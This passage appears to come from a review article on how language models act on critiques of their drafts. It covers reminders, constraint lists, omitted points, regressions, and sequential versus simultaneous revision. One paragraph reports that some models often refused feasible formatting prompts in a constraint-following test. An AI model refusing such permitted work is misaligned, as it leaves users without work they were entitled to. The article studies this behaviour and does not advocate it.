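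The wording of the request accompanying the critique mattered too. Imbue originally told the reviser to fix the issues identified. The softer instructions were to address an issue only when confident, or to skip any it couldn't fix safely. All of them reduced Sonnet's excess changes and ended its worst regressions, but made little difference to Opus. However, a reviser allowed to skip issues may correct the text only partially. That suits a team whose members will handle the skipped points themselves, but it could be a poor choice for someone who expects a finished text.

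### Repeating the request

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested whether a reminder helps models follow formatting constraints while doing another task. Three models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, received a constraint such as "use only capital letters" along with questions, arithmetic problems or an article to summarise. They followed it in 67 to 88 per cent of cases. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent when the prompt put the constraint under a heading that called it important and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above".

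Much of that rise may have occurred because the prompts without a reminder also contained a writing task, such as an essay, which the prompts with the reminder left out. Answers to the reminder prompts were about half as long in most conditions, so the models had less to write while following the constraint. Mittal also notes that he didn't test the heading and the closing sentence separately.

A second experiment is fairer and closer to a critique with several points. Mittal put one, two, three or five constraints into a prompt, with or without the closing reminder, and counted the answers that met all of them. The reminder raised the share of these answers by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Its effect in individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each condition had only ten prompts, so changes that large amount to two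 or three answers. The reminder referred to all the instructions at once and restated none of them. Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each constraint, which he didn't test.

MMMT-IF, an older benchmark from 2024, did repeat the requirements themselves. As Kutomanov describes it, models answered questions about images in conversations of up to 20 turns. Between questions, the user added requirements for the form of every later answer, such as a sentence length or a required word, up to a total of six. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 points on average. The models tested, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now well behind the leading ones.

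In those conversations, the requirements were scattered over many messages, and collecting them was part of the difficulty. A single critique lists its points together, so repeating them should help less. Those conversations more closely resemble cases where the critique doesn't mention a requirement from an earlier message, such as the promise about fines in the library notice. A sentence such as "keep the part about fines" would have repeated that requirement, though neither Mittal's experiments nor MMMT-IF involved revising a draft.

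### Advice tested on critiques and advice borrowed from lists

A new version of the manager's critique could combine all of this advice:

> 1. The reopening date is wrong. It should be Tuesday 11 March.
> 2. Cut the notice to under 40 words.
> 3. Make the tone more formal.
> 4. Add that readers can renew their loans online.
>
> Keep the part about fines, and please deal with all four points.

Experiments by Lee and colleagues and Dai and colleagues with feedback on drafts support the exact date and the explicit requests. Tests on critiques also support the lack of explanation, but those tests measured translation quality and lines of code changed, and the benefit in Imbue's trials appeared mainly with the weaker model. An explanation may still be necessary where the point would be unclear without it.

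The numbering and the closing reminder come from experiments with instruction lists, which found small effects that varied between models. The request to keep the part about fines comes from conversations in which requirements accumulated over many turns. Each addition takes the manager only a few words, and the numbers make it easier to check the new notice against the critique.

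## Which points get left out, and why?

The order of the points and the layout of the critique explain little about which points go unfixed, so the cause may lie in the points themselves. A common guess is that a model fixes the most salient point and neglects the rest. This is hard to test because "salient" can mean severe (the text is unusable until someone fixes the point), easy to fix, concrete (the point names the exact change), or close to the surface of the text (changing a few words in one place is enough).

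These meanings of salience lead to different predictions for the library manager's critique. The wrong date is the most severe problem, and it is also concrete, superficial and easy to fix. The joke matters less to readers than the online renewals do, but it can simply be deleted. The word limit is as concrete as the date, but no single edit meets it. A revision that fixes only the date and the joke therefore fits the guess if salience means ease or superficiality, but not if it means severity or concreteness.

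None of the revision experiments rated critique points on these properties and compared how often models fixed each kind. The closest evidence comes from experiments with lists of constraints.

### Constraints that fail first

Vasileva recorded how often models met each of her 36 types of constraint, both when it was the only one in the prompt and across all lists of one to twelve constraints. She also gave each answer a partial score, so a 48-word answer to a prompt that asked for exactly 50 words fails but scores about 0.96.

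The table shows ten of the types. The last column, calculated from her figures, gives the average partial score of the answers that failed.

| Constraint | Met when alone | Met over all lists | Partial score of failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% | about 95% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% | about 10% |
| Include a bullet list of a set length | 99% | 67% | about 10% |
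| Include a table of a set size | 94% | 64% | about 15% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% | about 45% |
| Start sentences with letters that spell a word | 99% | 50% | about 40% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% | about 35% |
| Use no word twice | 47% | 28% | about 70% |
| State the text's own word count correctly | 22% | 13% | about 40% |

How well models follow an instruction given alone is a poor guide to how well they follow it in a list. Models almost always succeeded in avoiding a word or writing a set number of paragraphs when that was the only instruction. Across all lists, they avoided the word 90 per cent of the time but wrote the right number of paragraphs only 40 per cent of the time. The success rate for structural constraints, which govern the overall shape of the text, fell by about 7.3 per cent of its starting value with each added constraint.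 The rate for lexical constraints, which govern the words and letters that may appear, fell by about 3.6 per cent.

Vasileva's explanation is that models must track some constraints through the whole text but can settle others with a single decision. As evidence, she reports that constraint types with a wide gap between partial score and success rate decline faster (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). She takes a wide gap as a sign that models understand the constraint but can't keep to it.

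The pattern in the table is better supported than this interpretation of it. A constraint type's success rate when alone predicts its decline almost as well as the gap does (a correlation of 0.57). The gap and the decline are also related by construction, since a success rate that falls faster has a lower average, which tends to widen the gap. The ban on a given letter is an exception too. It has one of the widest gaps, yet it keeps 95 per cent of its starting rate in lists of eight or more constraints. In 70.6 per cent of the violations Vasileva examined, the forbidden letter appeared in the first fifth of the answer, so the models usually broke the rule early instead of losing track of it.

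Her test also leaves out much of what critics complain about, such as tone, accuracy and coherence, because a program had to be able to check every constraint. Counting sentences automatically is also error-prone. An audit found that her programs had been treating tables and lists as prose, and she corrected this before the final analysis.

If the pattern carries over to critiques, models would be most likely to fix points that one passage can satisfy, such as a wrong date or a missing phrase. As the critique grows, they would be most likely to miss points about the length or structure of the whole text. This supports the version of the guess in which salience means closeness to the surface, though only by analogy.

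### Omitted, or attempted and wrong?

The last column of the table helps separate omissions from failed attempts. When models failed to include given words, a bullet list or a table, their answers earned 10 to 15 per cent of the partial score, so the required element was usually missing altogether. When they got the number of sentences or paragraphs wrong, their answers earned 35 to 45 per cent, which suggests that many partly met the requirement.

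For prohibitions, the partial score doesn't show whether the model tried to comply. A text that ignores a ban on the letter *k* still consists almost entirely of other letters, so it scores close to 100 per cent. Some of the lowest scores for required elements come from refusals and answers cut short, rather than from full texts that leave out one item.

In IFScale, the test with up to 500 required words, most errors on the longest lists were omissions. The task allows few other kinds of error, because a word is either in the report or missing, except in a few cases where the model uses the wrong form. The result therefore can't show that most errors would also be omissions when a critique asks for a shorter or friendlier text.

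Whether a model omits a point or gets it wrong probably depends on the kind of point. When a model mishandles a request to add something, it tends to leave the addition out, as with the missing sentence about renewals, whereas it tends to follow a request for a quantity only partly, as with the notice of 47 words. A user can spot an omission by looking for the new sentence, but has to count to find a wrong quantity.

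### Revisions that changed the wrong thing

Individual revisions show how a point can go unfixed even when the feedback is clear. Yen and colleagues read 115 attempts from 31 runs on 14 tasks. They started from cases they had noticed during their experiments, so the examples illustrate kinds of failure but not how common each one is.

In one task, the model plays an adviser on side hustles, small jobs people do alongside their main work, and its instructions tell it to decline questions on other subjects. The user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answers. The feedback shows that it should have declined. GPT-5.2 then revises its answer four times, changing the side hustle it recommends from painting at live events to pet portraits to painting on commission. Each version still argues that AI doesn't make painting irrelevant, so all five attempts fail the same criterion.

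Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback on the same task, added a refusal in its third attempt and passed in its fourth. The point could therefore be fixed, and the feedback was clear enough for another model. GPT-5.2 kept rewriting a detail that nobody had criticised and did not change the main argument.

In the other case, a programming task, the model has to write one function that detects whether an account's running balance ever falls below zero and another that checks several accounts. The task description mistakenly names both functions `below_zero`, but the tests use the name `any_account_below_zero` for the second. After a failed attempt, the feedback includes the failing call, with that name in it, and an instruction to use it to "fix the general logic".

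Qwen3 Coder Flash named its second function `below_zero` and failed. Its second, third and fifth attempts were identical to the first. In the fourth, it commented on the name mismatch, which it called "a copy-paste error in the main problem header", but kept the old name in the code. That attempt also contained a function header with no body, which caused a separate error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same feedback after its first attempt failed, changed the name but not the logic, and passed.

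The failure was partly due to the task. The function name that Qwen3 Coder Flash kept came from the task description, and the request to fix the logic pointed away from the real fault. Yen and colleagues left such defective tasks out of their main comparisons of coding scores. Even so, renaming a function is an easy, concrete and superficial correction, and the model had four chances to make it. The code it submitted didn't match the explanation it wrote.

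Each of these cases turns on one flagged problem, so neither shows a model choosing among several points. A third case does. GPT-5.2 had to review the material for a podcast under 18 requirements, and it also wrote the critiques of its own reviews, in the form of questions, with the grading criteria in view. Its first review failed four requirements:

- flag damaging generalisations about groups of people;
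- flag discriminatory interview questions;
- leave seriously unethical content for others to deal with, instead of rewriting it;
- label every item with one of three status levels.

The critique covered the generalisations and the labels, among other things. The second review fixed the generalisations but not the labels. The third passed on interview questions and unethical content but failed on generalisations again. The labels passed only in the fourth review, by which time the grader had also become more lenient about them. The fifth fixed the generalisations again but broke the rule on unethical content, so the run never passed.

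GPT-5.2 met the labelling requirement last, although it was the most superficial of the four. Claude Opus 4.7 also had trouble with the labels on this task, but fixed them in one revision by adding a legend and labelling each issue. A single run proves little about models in general, but GPT-5.2's shows that they don't always fix superficial problems first.

### Review comments that stay open

When responding to comments on scientific papers, the system in *AppliedScientist* resolved most weaknesses in execution but few objections to a paper's central idea, which it wasn't allowed to replace. Objections to the idea are usually more serious, so a point's severity doesn't ensure that it gets resolved.

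In the simulated conference of *LLM-REVal*, rewriting alone couldn't address about a quarter of the complaints. Even a concrete and prominent complaint about a missing experiment can go unresolved, because rewriting can't supply the missing data.

Other objections may stay open because they are poor objections. The same simulation put 100 papers by human authors through automated review, with up to six rounds of revision for those that scored too low. Some papers that human judges considered valuable kept receiving low scores however often the system revised them. The researchers traced this partly to the automated reviewer's bias against critical statements, such as discussions of risk or fairness. This finding concerns scores, not individual comments, but it suggests that a complaint that persists through several revisions is not always valid.

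### Attention spread over many items

One explanation for missed points is that a model has limited attention, and that each item in a long list gets too little of it. Zeng and colleagues tried to measure this in LLaMA3-8B. Their method starts from the probability of each token in the model's answer and asks how much it would change without a given token of the instruction:

importance of x for y = p(y | all the text before y) − p(y | the same text without x)

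Here x is a token in the instruction and y is a token in the answer. If the instruction asks for a reply in Spanish, removing the word "Spanish" should make the Spanish words in the answer much less likely, so "Spanish" has high importance. Removing every token in turn would take too much computation, so the researchers estimated the change from a gradient, which measures how much the output changes with a tiny change in x. They rescaled the values, summed them over the tokens of each constraint and averaged over the answer.

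Zeng and colleagues measured the importance of the constraints for 200 prompts in each of three orders: hard to easy, easy to hard, and mixed. The constraints were most important overall in the hard-to-easy order, where the model also complied best. Six of the eight types of constraint were also most important in that order. The exceptions were required content and prescribed openings or endings, whose success rates fell in that order. Zeng and colleagues call the link between importance and success strong, but they give no coefficient for it.

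The measurement can't show that low attention causes failure. It uses the answer the model wrote, and an answer that follows a constraint depends on that constraint almost by definition. If the model ignores a request for Spanish and writes in English, removing the word "Spanish" changes little, so the measured importance is low. A low value could be the result of an omission as easily as its cause. This importance also differs from the attention weights, which determine how the network combines information from earlier tokens.

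Changing the attention and measuring the effect is a better test. Vasileva describes an experiment of this kind by Lv, Qin and colleagues (*Attend to the Active*, 2026). They found that models spread their attention over all the sub-tasks in a prompt, including those that don't apply to the passage they are writing, and that performance fell from 60 to 48 per cent as the number of sub-tasks grew. Steering attention towards the active sub-task recovered 6 to 10 percentage points without retraining. This gives the attention explanation some support for instructions that contain several tasks, but for critiques it is a conjecture.

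### Stopping after an easy edit

A model might also make one visible change and treat the job as done. GPT-5.2's series of new side hustles seems to fit this pattern, since each revision differs from the last but doesn't address the complaint. But the outcome would look the same if the model had misread the feedback, or if its habit of answering the user's question outweighed the instruction to decline.

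Some indirect evidence counts against early stopping as the main cause. If models stopped too soon by accident, asking them to check the finished text should recover many of the missed items, but in Vasileva's test this check helped DeepSeek V4 Pro much more than Claude Opus 4.7. Repeated attempts in her test also tended to fail on the same prompts, even though nearly all the attempts were worded differently, which suggests that something in those prompts was difficult. Nobody has tested the early-stopping explanation on critiques, so it is a conjecture, and it may apply to some models more than others.

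### Information the model doesn't have

The best-tested explanation is that the model lacks the information it needs to make the correction. In Yen and colleagues' specialist tasks, models fixed twice as many failed criteria when the critic had the grading rubric as when it didn't.

Telling a model only that its attempt failed helps if the model can work out what went wrong, but not otherwise. On 85 Python tasks, this feedback raised the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved within five attempts by 17 to 26 percentage points, compared with five independent attempts. On the specialist tasks, the average gain across six models was one point. A capable model can find a fault by tracing through its code, but it can't discover a requirement that exists only in a rubric by rereading its answer.

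Missing information probably also affects which points in a critique go unfixed. The comment "The opening hours are out of date" identifies the problem, but a model without access to the new hours has to leave the old ones, invent new ones or ask. The experiments establish the effect only for feedback as a whole, so applying it to individual points is an inference, though the review comments that needed new experiments fit it well.

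### Points the model disputes

A model may leave a point unfixed because its training or the rest of the prompt favours another answer. The naming case is consistent with this, since the task description supported the old name and the feedback supported the new one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro often refused prompts in Vasileva's test, which is closer to open disagreement. The Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused fewer than 1 per cent of the feasible prompts they failed. Vasileva attributes the difference to how developers train their models to refuse, so whether a model disputes a point may depend more on that training than on the point itself.

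A model is sometimes right to dispute a point. In the annotated revisions of Yen and colleagues, 131 of 973 feedback messages (13 per cent) contained no valid request, after excluding defective coding tasks. Counting such requests as points left open is unfair to the model. Models may leave out valid points because they disagree with them, but this is a conjecture. Testing it would require asking models for their reasons, or comparing their responses to the same request with and without something in the prompt that contradicts it.

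### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they could go through a critique point by point and check each one. The evidence that reasoning reduces omissions is mixed, and most of it comes from tests that use lists of constraints. In the test by Harada and colleagues, o3-mini met all ten constraints far more often than any model without reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1 did so less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't using reasoning. Reasoning models such as o3 also did well in IFScale. These tests compare different models, so factors other than reasoning could explain the differences.

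Vasileva asked three models to plan before they wrote and compared the results with a control with the same token allowance. With eight constraints, her fitted curves give a success rate of 64 per cent per constraint, with or without the plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always wrote the plan, so the lack of an effect isn't due to models ignoring the request, although DeepSeek V4 Pro complied only 56 per cent of the time. All three models can already reason before they answer, which may be why a further plan didn't help.

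One of her examples suggests that reasoning can lead a model to narrowly miss a requirement it would otherwise have ignored. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose lengths form a palindrome, so that the first is as long as the last, the second as long as the sixth, and so on. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted sentences, counted the words and corrected itself several times, but two of the three pairs in its final answer were off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B, which doesn't reason in this way, met the constraint by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, though few readers would want the resulting text.

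Reasoning also counts toward a model's output limit, and an answer cut off at that limit omits any points the model hadn't yet addressed. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth to second among her 15 models. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro could handle four constraints instead of two before the share of complete answers fell below half. A developer who finds that a reasoning model skips points should therefore check the output limit before rewriting the critique.

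## Is it better to give all the points at once or one at a time?

Sending the points separately is an obvious way to stop a model from skipping some of them. A critic can choose between two procedures. Simultaneous revision puts every point in one request:

1. Send the draft y₀ with the points c₁, c₂, …, cₙ.
2. The model writes one revision, y₁.

Sequential revision sends one point per request and builds each version on the last:

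1. Start with the draft y₀ and set i = 1.
2. Send the current version, yᵢ₋₁, with the point cᵢ and no others.
3. The model writes yᵢ.
4. If points remain, increase i by one and go back to step 2. Otherwise yₙ is the final text.

Giving n points one at a time takes n revisions instead of one. If each request also includes the earlier versions, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + n texts in all, so four points mean reading ten texts and writing four. Sequential revision lets the model focus on one point at a time, but a later revision can undo an earlier fix. When the points arrive together, the model can look for a text that satisfies all of them, but it may leave some out.

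### The trade in numbers

Let p₁ be the chance that a model fixes a point sent alone, and pₙ the chance that it fixes each of n points sent together. Let r be the chance that one revision breaks any given requirement the text already meets, and let m be the number of requirements the draft met from the start. If all these events are independent and nothing broken is ever repaired, the chance that the final text is right in every respect is

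all at once: pₙⁿ × (1 − r)^m

one at a time: p₁ⁿ × (1 − r)^(nm + n(n − 1)/2)

With sequential revision, each of the m old requirements has to stay satisfied through n revisions, which gives mn chances for one to be broken. The first fix also has to last through the n − 1 revisions after it, the second through n − 2, and so on, which adds n(n − 1)/2 chances.

The table applies the formulas to a critique like the library manager's, with four points and four requirements already met. It sets p₁ at 95.6 per cent, the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash removed single flaws. One column for simultaneous revision uses the decline that Kutomanov measured in GPT-4o mini, which gives p₄ = 90 per cent. The other assumes almost no decline, with p₄ = 95 per cent.

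| Chance that a revision breaks a given requirement (r) | One at a time | All at once, steep decline | All at once, slight decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 66% | 81% |
| 1% | 67% | 64% | 78% |
| 2% | 54% | 61% | 75% |
| 5% | 27% | 54% | 66% |

Sequential revision is better only if r is below about 1.3 per cent even with the steep decline, and below about 0.14 per cent with the slight one. The formula underrates sequential revision in one respect, because a critic who reads each version can notice the damage and ask for a repair. It also treats all points as unrelated, which they often aren't.

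### Points that help or hinder each other

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, define three kinds of influence between constraints. Let S(C) be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a text satisfies constraint C, and let E be the average over the texts that a model might write. Then, for two constraints A and B,

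A enhances B if E[S(B) | A is satisfied] > E[S(B)]

A interferes with B if E[S(B) | A is satisfied] < E[S(B)]

A is neutral towards B if the two sides differ by no more than a small margin ε

The vertical bar means "given that". To measure the influence, the researchers sample 11 answers to a prompt and calculate the relative drop:

w(A→B) = (E[S(B)] − E[S(B) | A is satisfied]) / E[S(B)]

Suppose a model writes 20 library notices. Ten are under 40 words, 12 mention online renewals, and only three do both. Renewals are mentioned in 60 per cent of all the notices but in only 30 per cent of the short ones, so keeping notices short interferes with mentioning renewals, and w is (60 − 30)/60 = 0.5. Zhao and colleagues treat a value above 0.3 as a conflict.

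They stress that A may affect B differently from how B affects A, but their formula gives the same value both ways for constraints that a text either meets or misses. In the example, 50% of all notices are short but only 25% of those that mention renewals are, which again gives (50 − 25)/50 = 0.5. In general, w = 1 − P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)), where P is the share of texts that meet a constraint. Swapping A and B doesn't change this value, so the two directions can differ only when constraints get partial scores.

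The formula shows which demands tend to go together in finished texts, but a critic who sends points one at a time needs to know how editing the text for B affects A. For example, cutting a notice to 40 words may well delete the sentence on renewals, while adding that sentence may push the notice over the limit.

Zhao and colleagues use their measurements to prevent conflicts. For each conflicting pair of constraints, a model writes an extra instruction that reconciles the two, and the prompt includes it from the start. For a text that must be comprehensive but under 200 words, the instruction might be to use structured sections with bullet points for the key details. They compared this method with DeCRIM, which drafts an answer, checks each constraint and revises up to six times. GPT-4o wrote the answers in all three conditions below. The percentages are the share of conflicting constraints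 that the answers balanced.

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | DeCRIM (check and revise) | Conflicts reconciled first | Average turns, DeCRIM | Average turns, reconciled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 41.2% | 68.4% | 84.6% | 3.85 | 1.15 |
| ComplexBench | 28.5% | 54.2% | 73.9% | 4.20 | 1.28 |
| FollowBench | 35.8% | 61.5% | 80.2% | 4.05 | 1.22 |

Across all constraints, conflicting or not, the method beat DeCRIM by only 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The researchers say the gap is larger on conflicting constraints because DeCRIM checks each violation in isolation, so correcting one side of a conflict often breaks the other.

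That explanation is plausible, but the figures deserve caution. Zhao and colleagues compared their own method with a rival they had replicated themselves. They report that theirs needs 37 per cent more tokens on the first turn for prompts with many conflicts, which is hard to reconcile with 11 sampled answers per prompt. They also score a task by its least satisfied constraint, so when every constraint is a yes-or-no rule, the task score can't exceed the share of constraints met. Yet on IFEval, which consists largely of such rules, the task score exceeds that share for every model and method they report.

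### Fixing everything in the feedback and still failing

Better evidence of damage comes from revisions of actual drafts. Yen and colleagues found that many revisions that met every request in the feedback still failed the task, because they broke a criterion that the previous attempt had passed. This happened mainly on the specialist tasks and on AdvancedIF, where an answer has to meet many criteria, and less often in coding. The researchers counted a criterion as broken if it went from pass to fail and none of the requests referred to it. The count may be slightly too high, because the annotator didn't always link a request to every criterion it concerned.

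In the podcast review described earlier, GPT-5.2 twice broke a rule that its previous attempt had followed, and other models did the same. Qwen3.6 Max's first attempt failed only the requirement on status labels. Its second attempt fixed the labels but failed three other requirements, on private information, sourcing statistics, and content it should have left for others to handle. Its third attempt passed.

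Claude Opus 4.7 also moved from one failure to another. It fixed its two original failures in one revision, then missed discriminatory interview questions, then dangerous ones, and passed on its fourth attempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed immediately. The runs used different critics and graders, and at least one grader became more lenient, so some of the changes may come from the grading rather than the text.

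Each model in these runs received a single critique of all its failures, so regressions also occur when a model gets all the points at once. Every additional rewrite risks causing them.

On the specialist tasks, Yen and colleagues also measured how much correct work was lost, by comparing each model's first attempt with its best later one. When the critic had seen the grading rubric, the best later attempt failed 2.1 per cent of the criteria that the first had met. The share was 2.2 per cent when models tried again without seeing their earlier answer. Revising was therefore no riskier than starting afresh, but it still lost some of what was already right.

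If each of 14 satisfied criteria independently has a 2.1 per cent chance of being lost, about a quarter of the final texts lose at least one (1 − 0.979¹⁴ ≈ 26 per cent). The 2.1 per cent figure is a rough estimate of r, because it can cover up to four revisions, which biases it upwards, and counts only the best attempt, which biases it downwards. It still falls in the range where the table above favours sending all the points together.

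### Applying some feedback immediately and pooling the rest

An early system combined the two procedures. Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MAF*, had separate critics look for separate kinds of error in a model's reasoning, such as missing steps, redundant information or faulty code. Some critics triggered a revision as soon as they found something, which the researchers call eager refinement. The system pooled the comments of the others into one critique and revised once, which they call lazy refinement. One round worked as follows:

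1. For each eager critic in turn, collect its feedback and, if it asks for a change, revise the solution immediately.
2. Collect the feedback of all the lazy critics on the resulting solution.
3. If any of them asks for a change, revise once with all their comments together.

The eager critics were those whose comments could conflict with the other critics' comments. On mathematics problems, which the model solved by writing short Python programs, these were the critics for code syntax and variable names. If one comment asks the model to rename a variable and another refers to it by its old name, applying both in a single revision might produce a program that doesn't run. Renaming first avoids this if the other critics then read the new version.

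The researchers compared the combination with all-eager and all-lazy versions on 100 problems that contained irrelevant information. They ran each system both normally and with a check that stopped the revisions once the answer was correct. The numbers are counts of problems solved.

| Model and setting | No revision | All lazy | All eager | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, normal | 71 | 66 | 66 | 67 |
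| GPT-3.5, stopped when correct | 71 | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| ChatGPT, normal | 73 | 69 | 73 | 78 |
| ChatGPT, stopped when correct | 73 | 80 | 80 | 81 |

The combination was at least as good as either alternative in every row, but the margin was often one problem. Elsewhere in the paper, the same combined system with ChatGPT solved 79 and 84 problems instead of 78 and 81, so gaps of a few problems mean little. Both models are long out of date, and the test counts correct answers without tracking which comments the revisions addressed.

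The larger effect in the table is what Nathani and colleagues call over-refining. Without the stopping check, GPT-3.5 did worse when it revised its solutions than when it didn't, because it kept changing ones that were already right. The system also couldn't stop when one critic found no errors, because a revision for another critic might bring the old error back.

The researchers also had a practical reason to combine the procedures. Eager refinement rewrites the solution once per critic, which uses many tokens, while pooled feedback could become too long for the models of the time. They shortened the pooled feedback by deleting every comment that said a step looked fine.

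### Four ways to revise a summary

Yun and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They took summaries of documents from nine domains and used an automatic evaluator to list each summary's faults in faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. In a similar collection they built for training, summaries received about seven feedback items on average.

LLaMA-3.1-8B then revised the summaries through four pipelines:

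- **P1** uses feedback on one quality only and revises once.
- **P2** revises three times, for faithfulness, then completeness, then conciseness, and starts a new session each time.
- **P3** follows the same order but keeps the earlier steps in the conversation.
- **P4** gives all the feedback in a single prompt.

The scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on GPT-4o's judgments. Faithfulness is the share of sentences without factual errors, completeness is the share of key facts covered, and conciseness is the share of sentences that contain a key fact.

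| Pipeline | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| P1, faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| P1, completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| P1, conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| P2, one at a time, new sessions | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 | 71.6 |
| P3, one at a time, one conversation | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 70.7 |
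| P4, all at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 73.2 |

The P1 rows show how revising for one quality affects the others, a directed influence that the sampling formula misses. Feedback on completeness raised conciseness by 2.6 points, probably because sentences with key facts count towards both. Feedback on conciseness lowered completeness by 2.2 points, presumably because the model deleted sentences that held key facts. A critic who wants both therefore has reason to ask for cuts before additions.

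P2 and P3 did the opposite, and they lost most on completeness. Feedback on completeness alone raised the score by 15.6 points, but the three-step pipelines ended only 5.1 and 6.8 points above the original summaries. The conciseness step came last and probably removed part of what the completeness step had added. Faithfulness, which the model handled first, also ended lower than when it was the only goal. The sequential pipelines beat P4 on only one score, when P2 did better on conciseness, the last quality it worked on.

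Stale feedback may have contributed, because all the pipelines started from the same comments on the original summary. By the last step, the model was reading complaints about sentences that earlier revisions might have rewritten. A critic who reads each new version before sending the next point avoids this problem.

P4 had a modest lead in the average, at 1.6 points over P2 and 2.5 over P3, and it also led under other evaluators. With LLaMA-3.1-70B as the judge, P4 averaged 69.7, against 67.4 for P2 and 67.0 for P3. With G-Eval, an automatic method that scores from 1 to 5, P4 led by only 0.03 and 0.07. Three postgraduate students scored the summaries of 15 per cent of the documents, and their averages were 72.5 for P4, 69.2 for P2 and 69.3 for P3. In their scores, P4 raised faithfulness from 77.4 to 84.5, while the sequential pipelines left it at about 77 or 78. The students agreed only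 moderately on factual errors (0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Two results weaken the case for simultaneous revision. In the order test described earlier, P2 matched P4 (an average of 76.1 against 76.0) when completeness came last, so a good order can remove P2's disadvantage, though P2 needs three times as many calls. Feedback on completeness alone also beat P4 with all the feedback, by 73.8 to 73.2. The summaries were weakest on completeness, where P4 gained only 9.6 points, compared with 15.6 for the revision that addressed completeness alone. Some of that gap is presumably because models omit more points when the list is longer, although the competing demand for conciseness would have the same effect.

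A stronger model than LLaMA-3.1-8B might lose less in either procedure.

### Sending the remaining points again

A critic can combine the two approaches by giving all the points at once, then listing only those still open in each later message until none are left. If each round had an independent 80 per cent chance of fixing each remaining point and broke nothing, the chance of having fixed all of four points would be 41 per cent after one round, 85 per cent after two and 97 per cent after three.

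Real models gain more slowly, because they tend to fail again where they failed before and because revisions cause regressions. In the specialist tasks of Yen and colleagues, where each critique covered the latest attempt, five models worked on 30 tasks each. Of these 150 runs, 5 had succeeded after the first attempt, 23 after the second, 38 after the third, 53 after the fourth and 55 after the fifth. The first three revisions produced 48 of the 50 additional successes.

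The models made their gains at different stages. Gemini 3 Flash made six of its seven gains on its first revision, while GPT-5.2 made five of its eight on its third. The timing depends on the feedback as well as the model. Qwen3.6 Max made a fifth of its gains on the first revision in this test, but half or more in two runs with another critic and grader. A model that stops improving after one round may do better with a reworded critique.

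Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, found a similar pattern in programming tools that run a model's code, return the errors and ask for a repair. They tested six set-ups for writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages, each with three inexpensive models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini) and up to ten repairs. The table shows the percentage by which each repair increased the share of completed tasks, averaged over the models. For example, a rise from 20 to 22 per cent of tasks counts as a 10 per cent increase.

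| Set-up | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Largest gain in repairs 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
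| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests only in the feedback | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The researchers conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the achievable gain. The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model, and the two OpenCodeInterpreter rows show one reason. When the first prompt included the tests the code had to pass, there was little left to repair. When the model saw the tests only after it had failed, the first repair produced most of the gain. Later repairs added little in either version. Stating a requirement later when the critic could have stated it at the start adds an extra round, which is also an argument against holding points back.

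These results measure success on whole coding tasks, with one run per configuration. A tool's feedback can also reveal problems in stages, since tests can't run until the code compiles. A human critic can usually list every problem in the first message, so an ordinary text may need fewer than four rounds. In the checklist test by Lee and colleagues, the best models met nearly every item after four revisions, with most of the gain in the first.

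A critic who continues for several rounds should keep the earlier versions in the conversation. Yen and colleagues tested replacing the previous attempts with a summary, using 2,520 pairs of otherwise similar runs. The success rate barely changed in coding and on AdvancedIF, but it fell by 6.1 percentage points on the specialist tasks, by 7.2 on research reports and by 14.4 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. A summary probably loses the exact wording that the model needs to preserve what already passed, though the experiment didn't test the cause. Yun and colleagues' results are less clear on the value of memory, as P3 scored higher than P2 on completeness but lower on conciseness.

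### Which procedure to use, and in what order

For a critique of ordinary length, sending all the points at once is the better default. It takes one call, risks damaging the existing text in only one rewrite, and lets the model balance competing demands. The advantage should be greatest when the points concern the whole text and the model can handle several of them almost as reliably as one.

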